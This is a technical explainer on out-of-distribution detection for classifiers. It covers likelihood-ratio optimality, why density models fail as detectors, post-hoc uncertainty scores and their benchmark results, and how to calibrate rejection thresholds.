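| Setting | Share of ID photographs | Share of OOD photographs | OOD share / ID share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sky | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Underwater | 1% | 2% | 2 |
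| On the ground outdoors | 25% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Indoors | 70% | 20% | 0.3 |

If the system may reject at most 4% of ID photographs, it should reject every photograph of something in the sky, which catches 40% of OOD inputs. Underwater photographs are rarer in the training data, but rejecting them first would catch only 2% of OOD inputs and leave too little of the 4% to reject the sky photographs as well. The last column gives the useful measure, the number of OOD inputs caught per ID input rejected.

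For inputs with continuous values, densities replace the shares and the last column becomes the likelihood ratio:

L(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that thresholding this ratio is the best possible test between two fully specified distributions. For any false rejection rate, no other rule has a lower miss rate. (If many inputs share the same ratio, as in the table, hitting a rate exactly can require rejecting some of them at random.)

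The proof, which *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) sets out briefly, follows the reasoning in the table. Let R\* be the set of inputs whose ratio exceeds τ. Let R be the set that some rival detector rejects, with a false rejection rate no higher than that of R\*. Inputs in both sets count equally for both detectors, so only the inputs in one set and not the other matter. Because p_OOD(x) = L(x) p_ID(x), the inputs that only R\* contains catch more than τ OOD inputs per ID input lost, in proportion. The inputs that only R contains catch at most τ. It follows that

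caught by R\* − caught by R ≥ τ × (false rejection rate of R\* − false rejection rate of R) ≥ 0

The lemma doesn't depend on what makes the second distribution different. Paplhám and colleagues note that this distribution could contain new classes, corrupted images or another domain. For label-disjoint shift, p_OOD is the density of inputs from the new classes. The ratio doesn't use information about which known label is right, so the rule doesn't reject a photograph just because it could show either a cat or a dog.

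### Adding costs

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) defines OOD detection using a limit on false rejections, then also considers a version in which each error carries a penalty. The best rule in that version again thresholds the likelihood ratio.

To see why, let a false rejection cost c_R and a miss cost c_M, and let π again be the share of OOD inputs. The expected cost of rejecting x is proportional to (1 − π) c_R p_ID(x), and the expected cost of accepting it to π c_M p_OOD(x). Rejecting is cheaper when

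p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) > (1 − π) c_R / (π c_M)

Costs and the frequency of OOD inputs appear only on the right-hand side, so they change the threshold but not the score. Paplhám and colleagues attach the costs to the two error rates instead of to individual inputs, which gives the simpler threshold c_R / c_M.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reach the ratio from Bayes' rule. The probability that x is OOD, given what it looks like, is

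P(OOD | x) = π L(x) / (π L(x) + 1 − π)

This probability rises whenever L(x) rises, so thresholding one is the same as thresholding the other. More generally, if g is any strictly increasing function, then u(x) > τ exactly when g(u(x)) > g(τ). Taking the logarithm of a score or doubling it changes the threshold needed to reject the same inputs, but AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

A detector therefore needs only a score that ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) points out that an ordinary two-class classifier, trained with a suitable loss such as cross-entropy, approximates an increasing function of that ratio. Developers with representative samples of both ID and OOD inputs could train such a classifier without estimating either density, but a representative OOD sample is difficult to get.

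### An example with two bell curves

Suppose each input is a single number. ID inputs come from N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1), the same curve moved two units to the right. Dividing the densities gives

L(x) = exp(−(x − 2)² / 2) / exp(−x² / 2) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio rises with x, so the best rule is to reject large values of x. With 5% false rejections allowed, the cut-off is x = 1.645, and the rule rejects 63.9% of the OOD inputs.

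An intuitive alternative is to reject inputs that are rare in the training data. The ID density is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so this rule rejects inputs with |x| above 1.96, which again falsely rejects 5% of ID inputs. It catches only 51.6% of OOD inputs. Half of its false rejections are at values below −1.96, where almost no OOD inputs occur.

| Rule | Rejects, at 5% false rejections | OOD inputs caught | AUROC | FPR95, ID positive | FPR95, OOD positive |
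| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio | x > 1.645 | 63.9% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Low ID density | \|x\| > 1.96 | 51.6% | 85.5% | 48.4% | 67.1% |

In the last two columns, the figure for the low-density rule is 48% or 67%, depending on which class is treated as positive. The columns match for the likelihood ratio only because the two bell curves have the same shape.

Costs move the cut-off along the same line:

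| Share of OOD inputs | Cost of a miss / cost of a false rejection | Threshold for L(x) | Reject x above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 2.15 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.30 |

In the last row, OOD inputs are rare and a miss is no worse than a false rejection. The best policy there accepts about 90% of OOD inputs, because catching more would mean rejecting too many ordinary ones. In the row above, a miss is ten times as bad as a false rejection, so the system should reject any input whose probability of being OOD exceeds 9%.

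### Why a perfect model of the training data is not a perfect detector

The low-density rule in this example used the true density of the ID data, N(0, 1). It still caught 12 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than the likelihood ratio, because it used no information about where OOD inputs tend to be.

Rejecting inputs with low ID density assumes that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. If p_OOD is constant, the ratio L(x) is a constant divided by p_ID(x), so ranking inputs by L(x) is the same as ranking them by low ID density. Zhang and Wischik trace this assumption to Bishop's 1994 paper, and Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that density is the optimal score when the assumption holds. According to *FLatS* (2023), most detectors that measure distance from the training data implicitly make the same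 assumption.

The assumption can make a detector worse than guessing. Zhang and Wischik keep the ID inputs at N(0, 1) but draw the OOD inputs from a much narrower bell curve, also centred on 0, so they cluster where the ID density is highest. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, rejecting inputs with low ID density gives an AUROC of 6%. The likelihood ratio, which here rejects values close to 0, gives 94%.

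Zhang and Wischik describe a similar result with real images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models, which learn a density for whole images, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The models gave a higher density to pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 test images. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers sit inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, with a similar average and less variation.

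Images unlike any training example can get a high density because density is probability per unit of volume. In high dimensions, a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability because its volume is tiny. For example, the density of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 away from it.

This led some researchers to test whether an input is typical, meaning that its log-density is close to the average for the training distribution. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which feature one checks. In the 1,000-dimensional case, the centre looks very unusual by its distance from the origin but normal by the average of its coordinates.

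Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give a more general reason to distrust density. An image can be stored as pixel values, as a compressed file or in many other ways that preserve all its information, and whether it is OOD shouldn't depend on the format. Density does depend on it. If an invertible function f changes the representation, the new density is

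p′(f(x)) = p(x) / |J(x)|

where |J(x)| measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density, and squeezing raises it. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some invertible f makes the ID density completely flat, so that neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any input from any other. They can also choose f to reverse the original ranking.

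The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because p_OOD and p_ID are both divided by the same |J(x)|, which cancels. In the bell-curve example, replacing each x with its percentile under N(0, 1) makes the ID density uniform between 0 and 1. The low-density rule then gives every input the same score, while the likelihood ratio still detects 63.9% of OOD inputs while rejecting 5% of ID inputs.

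*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failures on images to models that estimate the density badly, rather than to density itself. This explanation is plausible for clearly separate classes. The bell curves in the mathematical examples overlap everywhere, but if CIFAR-10's true distribution never produces a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and a threshold would reject them all. So the examples prove that a perfect density model can fail, but not that this caused the failures on house numbers.

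### Experiments with density models

Li and colleagues tested whether better models of the training data make better detectors. They start with the same two bell curves, N(0, 1) for ID and N(2, 1) for OOD, and model the ID data as N(μ, 1). Setting μ to 0 gives the perfect model, but detection is best as μ moves towards minus infinity. Density then falls steadily as x rises, so ranking inputs by low density approaches ranking them by the likelihood ratio. Most of the improvement is already there at μ = −1, where the model's mean is off by a full standard deviation but its AUROC is 91.9%, against 85.5% for the perfect model.

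They found the same conflict in three experiments with neural networks:

- **Network features.** They ran ImageNet photographs through a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fitted one bell-shaped cloud per class to its internal features. They then made the fit gradually worse by replacing the measured shape of the clouds with a plain sphere. As the likelihood of the ID data fell, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.
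- **Faces.** They trained normalizing flows, a kind of generative model with a computable density, on photographs of celebrities and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors. AUROC first rose as the fit improved, but eventually fell again.
- **A diffusion model.** Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and their error at this task gives an approximate density. A model trained on ImageNet detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well, but it failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on that collection.

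These experiments show that a better fit to the training data is not a reliable sign of better detection. They don't show whether detection fails because the objective is wrong or because the density is badly estimated. A network that fits its training images well can still assign a wrong density to textures, and Li and colleagues themselves point to the assumptions built into such models, which make the density depend more on local pixel patterns than on what an image shows.

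Modelling the training data in finer detail can also make a detector worse. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate model of the breeds makes every dog look far more out-of-distribution than any cat. A coarser model would be better for detecting foxes and aeroplanes.

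The choice of representation may explain why some results are more encouraging. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the density of features from pre-trained networks instead of the density of pixels. Density then performed about as well as the best existing detectors. They conclude that the trouble comes from properties of pixel space rather than from an inherent flaw in likelihood. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument, since a good representation can spread the classes out so that low density happens to coincide with being new. But success then depends on the representation as well as the density.

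### Choosing the missing density

The best rule depends on p_OOD, the distribution of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that p_OOD would have to represent every class outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without some assumption about which OOD distributions matter.

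Zhang and Wischik show that many detectors amount to a likelihood ratio with a stand-in for p_OOD. Some researchers use a large collection of other images as the stand-in. Ren and colleagues altered training images to destroy their content while preserving their background, then compared an input's density under the original and altered data. Features common to both, such as a plain sky, roughly cancel. Serrà and colleagues corrected the density for how well an ordinary compression program could shrink the image, because simple images tend to get a high density whatever they show. This correction is equivalent to assuming that OOD images are more often simple than complex.

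Even a score based on the classifier's doubt between known labels fits this pattern. Zhang and Wischik show that it corresponds to an OOD distribution of ID-like inputs, weighted towards those the classifier is undecided about. An aeroplane that the classifier confidently calls a cat would be rare in that distribution. Each stand-in distribution is a guess about future inputs, and Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose one that works for many kinds of input.

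### The objection that one bit is too coarse

The likelihood ratio is the best score for deciding whether to accept or reject an input, but the person who handles a rejected input may also want to know what kind of shift it shows. Jaziri and colleagues argue that different shifts call for different interventions. A noisy image may need cleaning, a corrupted one may need to be discarded, and a new class may be a reason to retrain the model. Their proof about single scores, described earlier, implies that one number can't always distinguish these cases.

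Their alternative, DISC, describes each input with many numbers. It adds increasing amounts of noise to the image and uses a diffusion model trained on ID data to remove the noise. At each noise level, it compares the noisy and cleaned versions in several ways, including pixel differences, visual structure and texture. A cropped pattern of black pixels and an unfamiliar animal may be equally unusual overall but affect different comparisons.

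Jaziri and colleagues tested whether these numbers could be used to identify which of five OOD sets an image came from. For models trained on CIFAR-10, these were the four sets described earlier plus training-class images with parts blacked out. Using DISC's numbers, a small neural network trained on labelled examples of the sets identified the right one 71% of the time, compared with 53% using the best single score. But the combined scores of all the ordinary detectors also gave 71%, so on CIFAR-10 most of the gain came from using several numbers rather than from the diffusion model.

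On ImageNet, where the sets included corrupted photographs, unusual examples of known classes and new classes, DISC did better than the combined scores, with 62% against 34%. It was also competitive at plain detection. Its AUROC was 83% on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary detector reached 84%, and 74% on ImageNet, where the best ordinary detector reached 65%. Its drawback is computing time, because it has to run the diffusion model at many noise levels for each image.

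These results support the claim that one number discards useful information, but they don't show that the accept-or-reject decision should have more outcomes. DISC makes a binary decision from its many numbers, using a method fitted only to ID data, and identifies the kind of shift in a separate step. A system can likewise withhold the prediction first and then examine the rejected input in more detail. If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector performs like the likelihood ratio in the bell-curve example, this slower analysis would run on fewer than 6% of inputs.

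The later analysis can't recover OOD inputs that the detector accepted, and it needs the original image because the score alone may not contain enough information for a diagnosis. It also can't determine which shifts the system should reject. Jaziri and colleagues count flipped photographs of known classes as OOD, but a flipped photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so under the label-disjoint definition the system should accept it. A detector that sends it for diagnosis has already made a false rejection.

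## Turning a classifier's output into an uncertainty score

The OOD density is unknown, so developers replace the likelihood ratio with a score computed from the classifier they already have, hoping that it ranks inputs in roughly the same order. Such post-hoc scores require no examples of OOD inputs, an advantage that Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger note in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026).

A network computes its prediction in stages, and a score can use the numbers from any of them. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, h(x), from which the last layer computes the logits z_k. Softmax then gives the probabilities p_k. The main scores are:

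| Score | Formula for u(x) | Computed from | Assumption about OOD inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − MSP | 1 − max_k p_k | Probabilities | No label gets a high probability |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ_k p_k log p_k | Probabilities | The probability is spread over several labels |
| Maximum logit | −max_k z_k | Logits | No label gets a high logit |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) | Logits | The logits are low overall |
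| Mahalanobis distance | min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k) | Features | The features are far from the centre of every class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖h − h_(j)‖ | Features | Few training examples have similar features |
| Mutual information | H(average p) − average H(p) | Probabilities from several models | The models disagree |

Here μ_k is the average feature vector of class k, C describes how the features vary within a class, h_(j) is the j-th closest training example, and H is entropy. Many papers reverse the signs so that a high score means the input is in-distribution (ID).

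### Scores from probabilities and logits

MSP uses only the top probability, whereas entropy uses all of them. Suppose the top label gets 50%. If one other label gets the other 50%, entropy is 0.69. If 100 other labels share it equally, entropy is 3.0, although 1 − MSP is 0.5 in both cases. With only two labels, the top probability determines the other one, so the two scores always rank inputs identically. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score similar to entropy and found that its AUROCs correlated highly with MSP's.

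The maximum logit and the energy keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The three quantities are related by

log MSP = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The log-sum-exp is at least as high as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log N, where N is the number of labels. This limit is 2.3 for 10 labels and 6.9 for 1,000. The two scores are almost equal when one logit is much higher than the rest, which helps explain why they often perform alike. In *MahaVar* (2026), both have an average AUROC of 80.3% on classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

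Xu and Yang justify energy by relating it to the density of the input. If exp(z_k) were proportional to the joint density of the input and label k, summing over all labels would give the ID density, up to a constant, and a high energy would mean a low density. Standard training doesn't guarantee this proportionality, because adding 5 to every logit for one training image lowers its energy by 5 without changing its probabilities or the training loss. The score therefore depends on trained networks tending to produce lower logits for unfamiliar inputs, which the loss doesn't require.

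### Three inputs and four scores

Suppose a classifier has three labels, cat, dog and rabbit, and receives three photographs. The table shows the scores and the decisions under one possible set of thresholds:

| Photograph | Logits | MSP | 1 − MSP | Entropy | Minus maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.13 | −5 | −5.02 |
| B | (2, 1.5, 1) | 0.506 | 0.494 | 1.02 | −2 | −2.68 |
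| C | (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.13 | −10 | −10.02 |
| Threshold | | | 0.3 | 0.5 | −6 | −6 |
| Rejected | | | B | B | A and B | A and B |

All four scores rank B as the most likely to be OOD, but they differ on how A compares with C. Each of C's logits is exactly 5 higher than the matching logit for A, so softmax gives both photographs the same probabilities. A threshold on energy can accept one and reject the other, but no threshold on MSP or entropy can.

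Whether the system should reject A depends on the usual energies of ID photographs. If nearly all have energies around −10, A is unusual, and −6 is a sensible threshold. If many have energies around −5, the same threshold would reject too many ID photographs. An energy threshold of −4 would reject only B, as MSP does.

The scores can also rank inputs in opposite orders. A fourth photograph with logits (10, 10, 0) has an MSP of 0.50, so 1 − MSP ranks it as the most likely of the four to be OOD. Its energy is −10.69, the lowest of the four, so energy ranks it as the least likely. The cat and dog logits are equal, so the output does not favor either class, but both are high, which strongly suggests that the photograph shows one of the known animals.

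### Distances between features

The last layer discards information when it turns features into logits. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) has 512 features and 10 logits. The last layer is linear, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Logit-based scores therefore cannot detect anything unusual in those directions, which *CORE* (2026) calls a blind spot, but a score computed from the features can.

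To use the Mahalanobis distance, developers run the training images through the network and compute the average features of each class. They also estimate a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features vary around those averages and which features vary together. A new input's score is its distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to that variation.

For example, suppose a class is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre, but their scores are (3/3)² = 1 and (3/1)² = 9. The second point is much more likely to be rejected because members of this class often vary by 3 units horizontally but rarely vertically.

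The score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Yahiaoui and colleagues note that the features of deep networks may not satisfy this. If the assumption holds, a large distance to every class means a low ID density, so the score has the weakness described earlier, that it doesn't account for where OOD inputs tend to be.

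One common modification is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which *MM++* (2026) describes as the distance to a class minus the distance to a single background cloud, normally fitted to the training features of all classes together. This is equivalent to a likelihood ratio in which the background cloud stands in for the OOD density. The score then depends less on features that are unusual for every class and more on whether the input fits a particular class. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that this change raises AUROC from 59% to 80% on new classes similar to those of CIFAR-100.

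The other modification, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing distances, so only the vector's direction matters. In *MahaVar*'s experiments, this rescaling raises the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 67% to 83%, the highest of the standard scores compared.

Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a new input's features are from those of the j-th closest stored training image. Krumpl and colleagues tried values of j from 50 to 1,000. The method requires no assumption about the shape of a class, but it does rely on images of known classes having closer neighbours than images of new ones. Whether they do depends on the features.

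Storing the training features also takes more memory. For Ray's network, trained on 45,000 images, this means storing about 23 million numbers, compared with about 270,000 for the Mahalanobis averages and covariance matrix. Yahiaoui and colleagues add that developers must maintain a searchable index of these features and update it when the training data change.

### Disagreement between models

The scores so far use one trained network. An ensemble uses several, trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Bayesian methods also use many plausible versions of a network, to represent uncertainty about which one is right. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by running one network several times, with different units randomly switched off each time.

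For M models, mutual information is

u(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m))

where p^(m) is the prediction of model m and p̄ is the average prediction. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, describe the formula as total uncertainty minus the part that would remain even if the true label probabilities were known. The difference is called epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge.

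Suppose an ensemble has two cat-and-dog classifiers. If both give 50% to each label, the average prediction is also 50–50, and mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If one gives 99% to cat and the other 99% to dog, the average is still 50–50, but each model's entropy is only 0.06, so mutual information is about 0.64. MSP computed from the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish two uncertain models from two confident models that disagree.

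The score assumes that training makes the models agree on known classes but not necessarily on other inputs. Hofman and colleagues tested the score with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using ensembles, dropout and a third approximation. Its AUROC was 83% to 87% for detecting images from CIFAR-100, photographs of places and pictures of house numbers. A measure that is zero whenever all the models choose the same top label reached only 70% to 83%. Differences in how strongly the models favour a label are therefore useful even when the models agree on the label.

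This comparison covered only measures of epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't show that mutual information beats simpler scores. Ray found that an ensemble of five networks, scored by the variance of their predictions, had an average AUROC of 88% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 90% with a single network. Ray's own method reached 95%, but its final stage was trained partly on pictures of house numbers, and different pictures of house numbers formed one of the three test sets. This gave the method an advantage over the other scores.

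### A good ranking from a bad probability

In their 2016 tests of MSP, Hendrycks and Gimpel recorded each classifier's top probability on held-out examples and on examples from another source, then measured how well it separated the two groups. Some of their results were:

| Classifier trained on | OOD examples | Average top probability on OOD examples | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
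| Handwritten digits | Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | Five other subjects | 65% | 75% |
| Parts of speech in newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The weblog test has no new labels. Among the other tests in the table, MSP did worst on the newsgroups, where the new subjects came from the same collection as the known ones. Scenes, by contrast, look very different from the centred objects in CIFAR-10.

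A detector that relies on low confidence separated the noise well even though the classifier was 91% confident on average. This is possible because AUROC depends on how the two groups' scores compare. The digit classifier made errors on only 1.7% of its test images and could give most real digits a probability very close to 100%, which would make 91% unusually low. Average confidence on weblogs was similar, at 93%, but AUROC was only 61% because the scores for weblogs and newswire overlapped much more.

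A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 91% of the predictions it makes with 91% confidence should be correct. The digit classifier is badly calibrated on noise, since none of its predictions there can be correct, but MSP can still rank most noise images as more uncertain than most digits. Raising every probability to the tenth power would turn 91% into 39% and 99% into 90%. This would change the calibration but not the ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same.

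Calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Suppose a detector assigns every input a 10% chance of being OOD, and 10% of inputs really are OOD. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 50% because every input gets the same score.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, can have little effect on how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. It divides all the logits by one number, T, which developers choose to make the probabilities fit held-out ID data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that temperature scaling raised the AUROC of MSP from 88.0% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 80.9% on CIFAR-100.

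Ray writes that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of scores unchanged. That always holds for two labels, but it can fail with three or more. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.79, and (2, 1, −3) give 0.73. Dividing the logits by 2 reverses the order, with MSPs of 0.58 and 0.59. Such reversals explain how temperature scaling can change AUROC. *RankOOD* reports small changes, which suggests that the reversals made little difference overall.

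### Which scores lead in current benchmarks

Many recent comparisons use OpenOOD, a public benchmark that supplies trained classifiers and fixed test sets. It divides the tests into near-OOD, where the new classes resemble the known ones, and far-OOD, where the classes are less similar and the images often look different too. Yahiaoui and colleagues report the AUROCs below for two classifiers trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

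| Score | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − MSP | 76% | 74% | 85% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis | 55% | 79% | 74% | 93% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77% | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71% | 74% | 90% | 91% |
| ASH | 78% | 53% | 96% | 52% |

ASH removes many of the network's internal activations and adjusts the rest before computing a score, usually energy. It is the best of these five methods on ResNet-50 but close to guessing on the transformer. The Mahalanobis distance is the worst on ResNet-50 but joint best on far-OOD images with the transformer. SCALE, a later variant of ASH, does better than ASH on ResNet-50, with 81% and 97%, but the comparison has no transformer results for it.

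The ranking of the scores also depends on the ID data. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance reaches an AUROC of 91%, MSP 88% and ASH 75%. The ranking can also depend on the measure of performance. In the same CIFAR-10 test, Xu and Yang report AUROCs of about 88% for both MSP and energy, but FPR95s of 48% for MSP and 61% for energy. Someone who planned to accept 95% of ID inputs would therefore miss more OOD inputs with energy.

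*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most difficult recent test. It uses 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that had ImageNet labels but show objects from none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, that was originally labelled "electric ray". Because the images came through the same collection process as the in-distribution data, a detector is less able to succeed by recognising that they came from a different source. Human annotators had mistaken each object for a known class, so these are unusually hard examples.

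Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight classifiers. The FPR95s for some of them were:

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − MSP | 86% | 71% | 80% |
| Maximum logit | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Energy | 89% | 67% | 71% |
| Mahalanobis | 91% | 67% | 93% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80% | 65% | 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92% | 75% | 84% |

EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B are large transformers trained on far more images than ResNet-50 was. A score from the Mahalanobis family had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight classifiers, always in a version that rescales the features. But even the best combination, relative Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B, accepted 64% of the OOD images. With 655 images, each miss rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 percentage points, so small gaps between the leading scores are weak evidence that one is better.

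On older test sets, EVA02-L did much better. Its lowest miss rate was 17% on NINCO, a hand-checked collection of new classes, and 1% on a collection of plants. Some older sets also inflated miss rates because they contained images of known classes, which a detector should accept. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 sets with smaller samples from which other researchers had removed such images, and the average of the best miss rates fell from 23% on the original sets to 12% on the cleaned samples.

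Vision-language models, for which the user types the labels, allow another kind of score. Developers can give the model a second list of "negative" labels, naming things that are not among the known classes. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that goes to the negative labels:

u(x) = Σ_m a(x, n_m) / [Σ_k a(x, t_k) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)]

Here t_k are the known labels, n_m are the negative labels, and a is an exponential measure of how well an image matches a label. The negative labels stand in for the missing OOD distribution, so the result depends on how well they represent it.

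Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class. Across eight vision-language models, the average miss rate was 59% with these labels and 75% with dictionary words chosen to be unlike the known classes. The best model had a miss rate of 51% with the close relatives. When the researchers supplied the true names of the OOD objects, the average fell to 14%. The models could therefore recognise most of the objects when given the right names, but a deployed system wouldn't have those names.

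### How far the ranking depends on the model

To isolate the effect of training method, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Comparing a ResNet-50 with a transformer would also have varied the architecture, the size and often the training data. They tested 21 scores on eight OOD sets. Differences between types of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between model and score explained another 21%, far more than the choice of model or the choice of score explained by itself. This interaction means that a score's performance relative to the others changed from one model to another.

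SCALE had the best average rank, though only about 5 out of 21. It often did very well on the standard version of ResNet-50 but was less consistent on other versions. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on activation patterns that newer training methods change. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers, came second on average and varied less. MSP ranked among the weaker scores.

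Averaged over all the scores, detection AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, which labels 76% of ImageNet images correctly, and fell slightly above it. Some techniques that improve accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also narrow the range of the maximum logits, so the values for ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

The same score can give different results on different features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applied nearest-neighbour distance to features from several large pre-trained models of the same architecture, with ImageNet as the ID data. Features from DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, beat those from all the other models by a large margin.

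Krumpl and colleagues consider the top-ranked scores on established benchmarks a reasonable choice for a classifier trained in the standard way. If the classifier was trained with newer methods, they recommend either using scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest-neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, or testing scores separately on the model itself. In their own comparison, they chose settings such as the number of neighbours using a validation set that included OOD images. A developer without such images would have to rely on default settings, which Krumpl and colleagues say are typically tuned to standard training.

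## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

Once developers have chosen a score, they still need a threshold for it. They rarely have examples of the OOD inputs the system will receive, so they usually work from ID inputs alone and aim to accept a high share of them, such as 95%, as *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes. The standard procedure is:

1. Set aside some ID inputs that play no part in training. These are the calibration set.
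2. Compute u(x) for each of them and sort the scores.
3. Take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ, so that 5% of the calibration scores lie above it.
4. In deployment, reject every input whose score exceeds τ.

This sets the false rejection rate at about 5%, but it doesn't determine the miss rate. Suppose the score were a random number unrelated to the photograph. The procedure would still reject 5% of ID dogs, as intended, but it would miss 95% of OOD aeroplanes. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that ID data are enough to choose a tolerable false rejection rate, but that trading it off against missed OOD inputs would require examples of both kinds.

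A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many of the inputs it should reject at a given threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, set thresholds for factory inspection using 150 images of defect-free parts and treated defective parts as the inputs to reject. One detector had an average AUROC of 97% but caught only 71% of small defects at its threshold. When Deng repeated the test with three different random splits of the defect-free images, AUROC hardly changed, but the share of small defects caught ranged from 46% to 88%.

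### How much the calibration sample matters

With 200 calibration photographs, the 95th percentile is the 190th lowest score. The 200 scores divide the number line into 201 gaps, and a new ID input is equally likely to fall into any of them. Eleven gaps lie above the 190th score, so the false rejection rate averages 11/201 = 5.5%, slightly more than intended. Using the 191st score instead leaves ten gaps above it and lowers the average to 5.0%. For N calibration scores and a target rate α, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to take the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.

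That average is over many possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. If the 200 photographs happen to include few unusual dogs, the threshold will be too low and the system will reject too many dogs for as long as it stays in use. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the exact distribution of the true false rejection rate across calibration sets. If no two scores are tied, it is

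Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

For n = 200 and α = 5%, the true rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets would give a true rate above 7.5%. The distribution is the same for every score and every kind of data.

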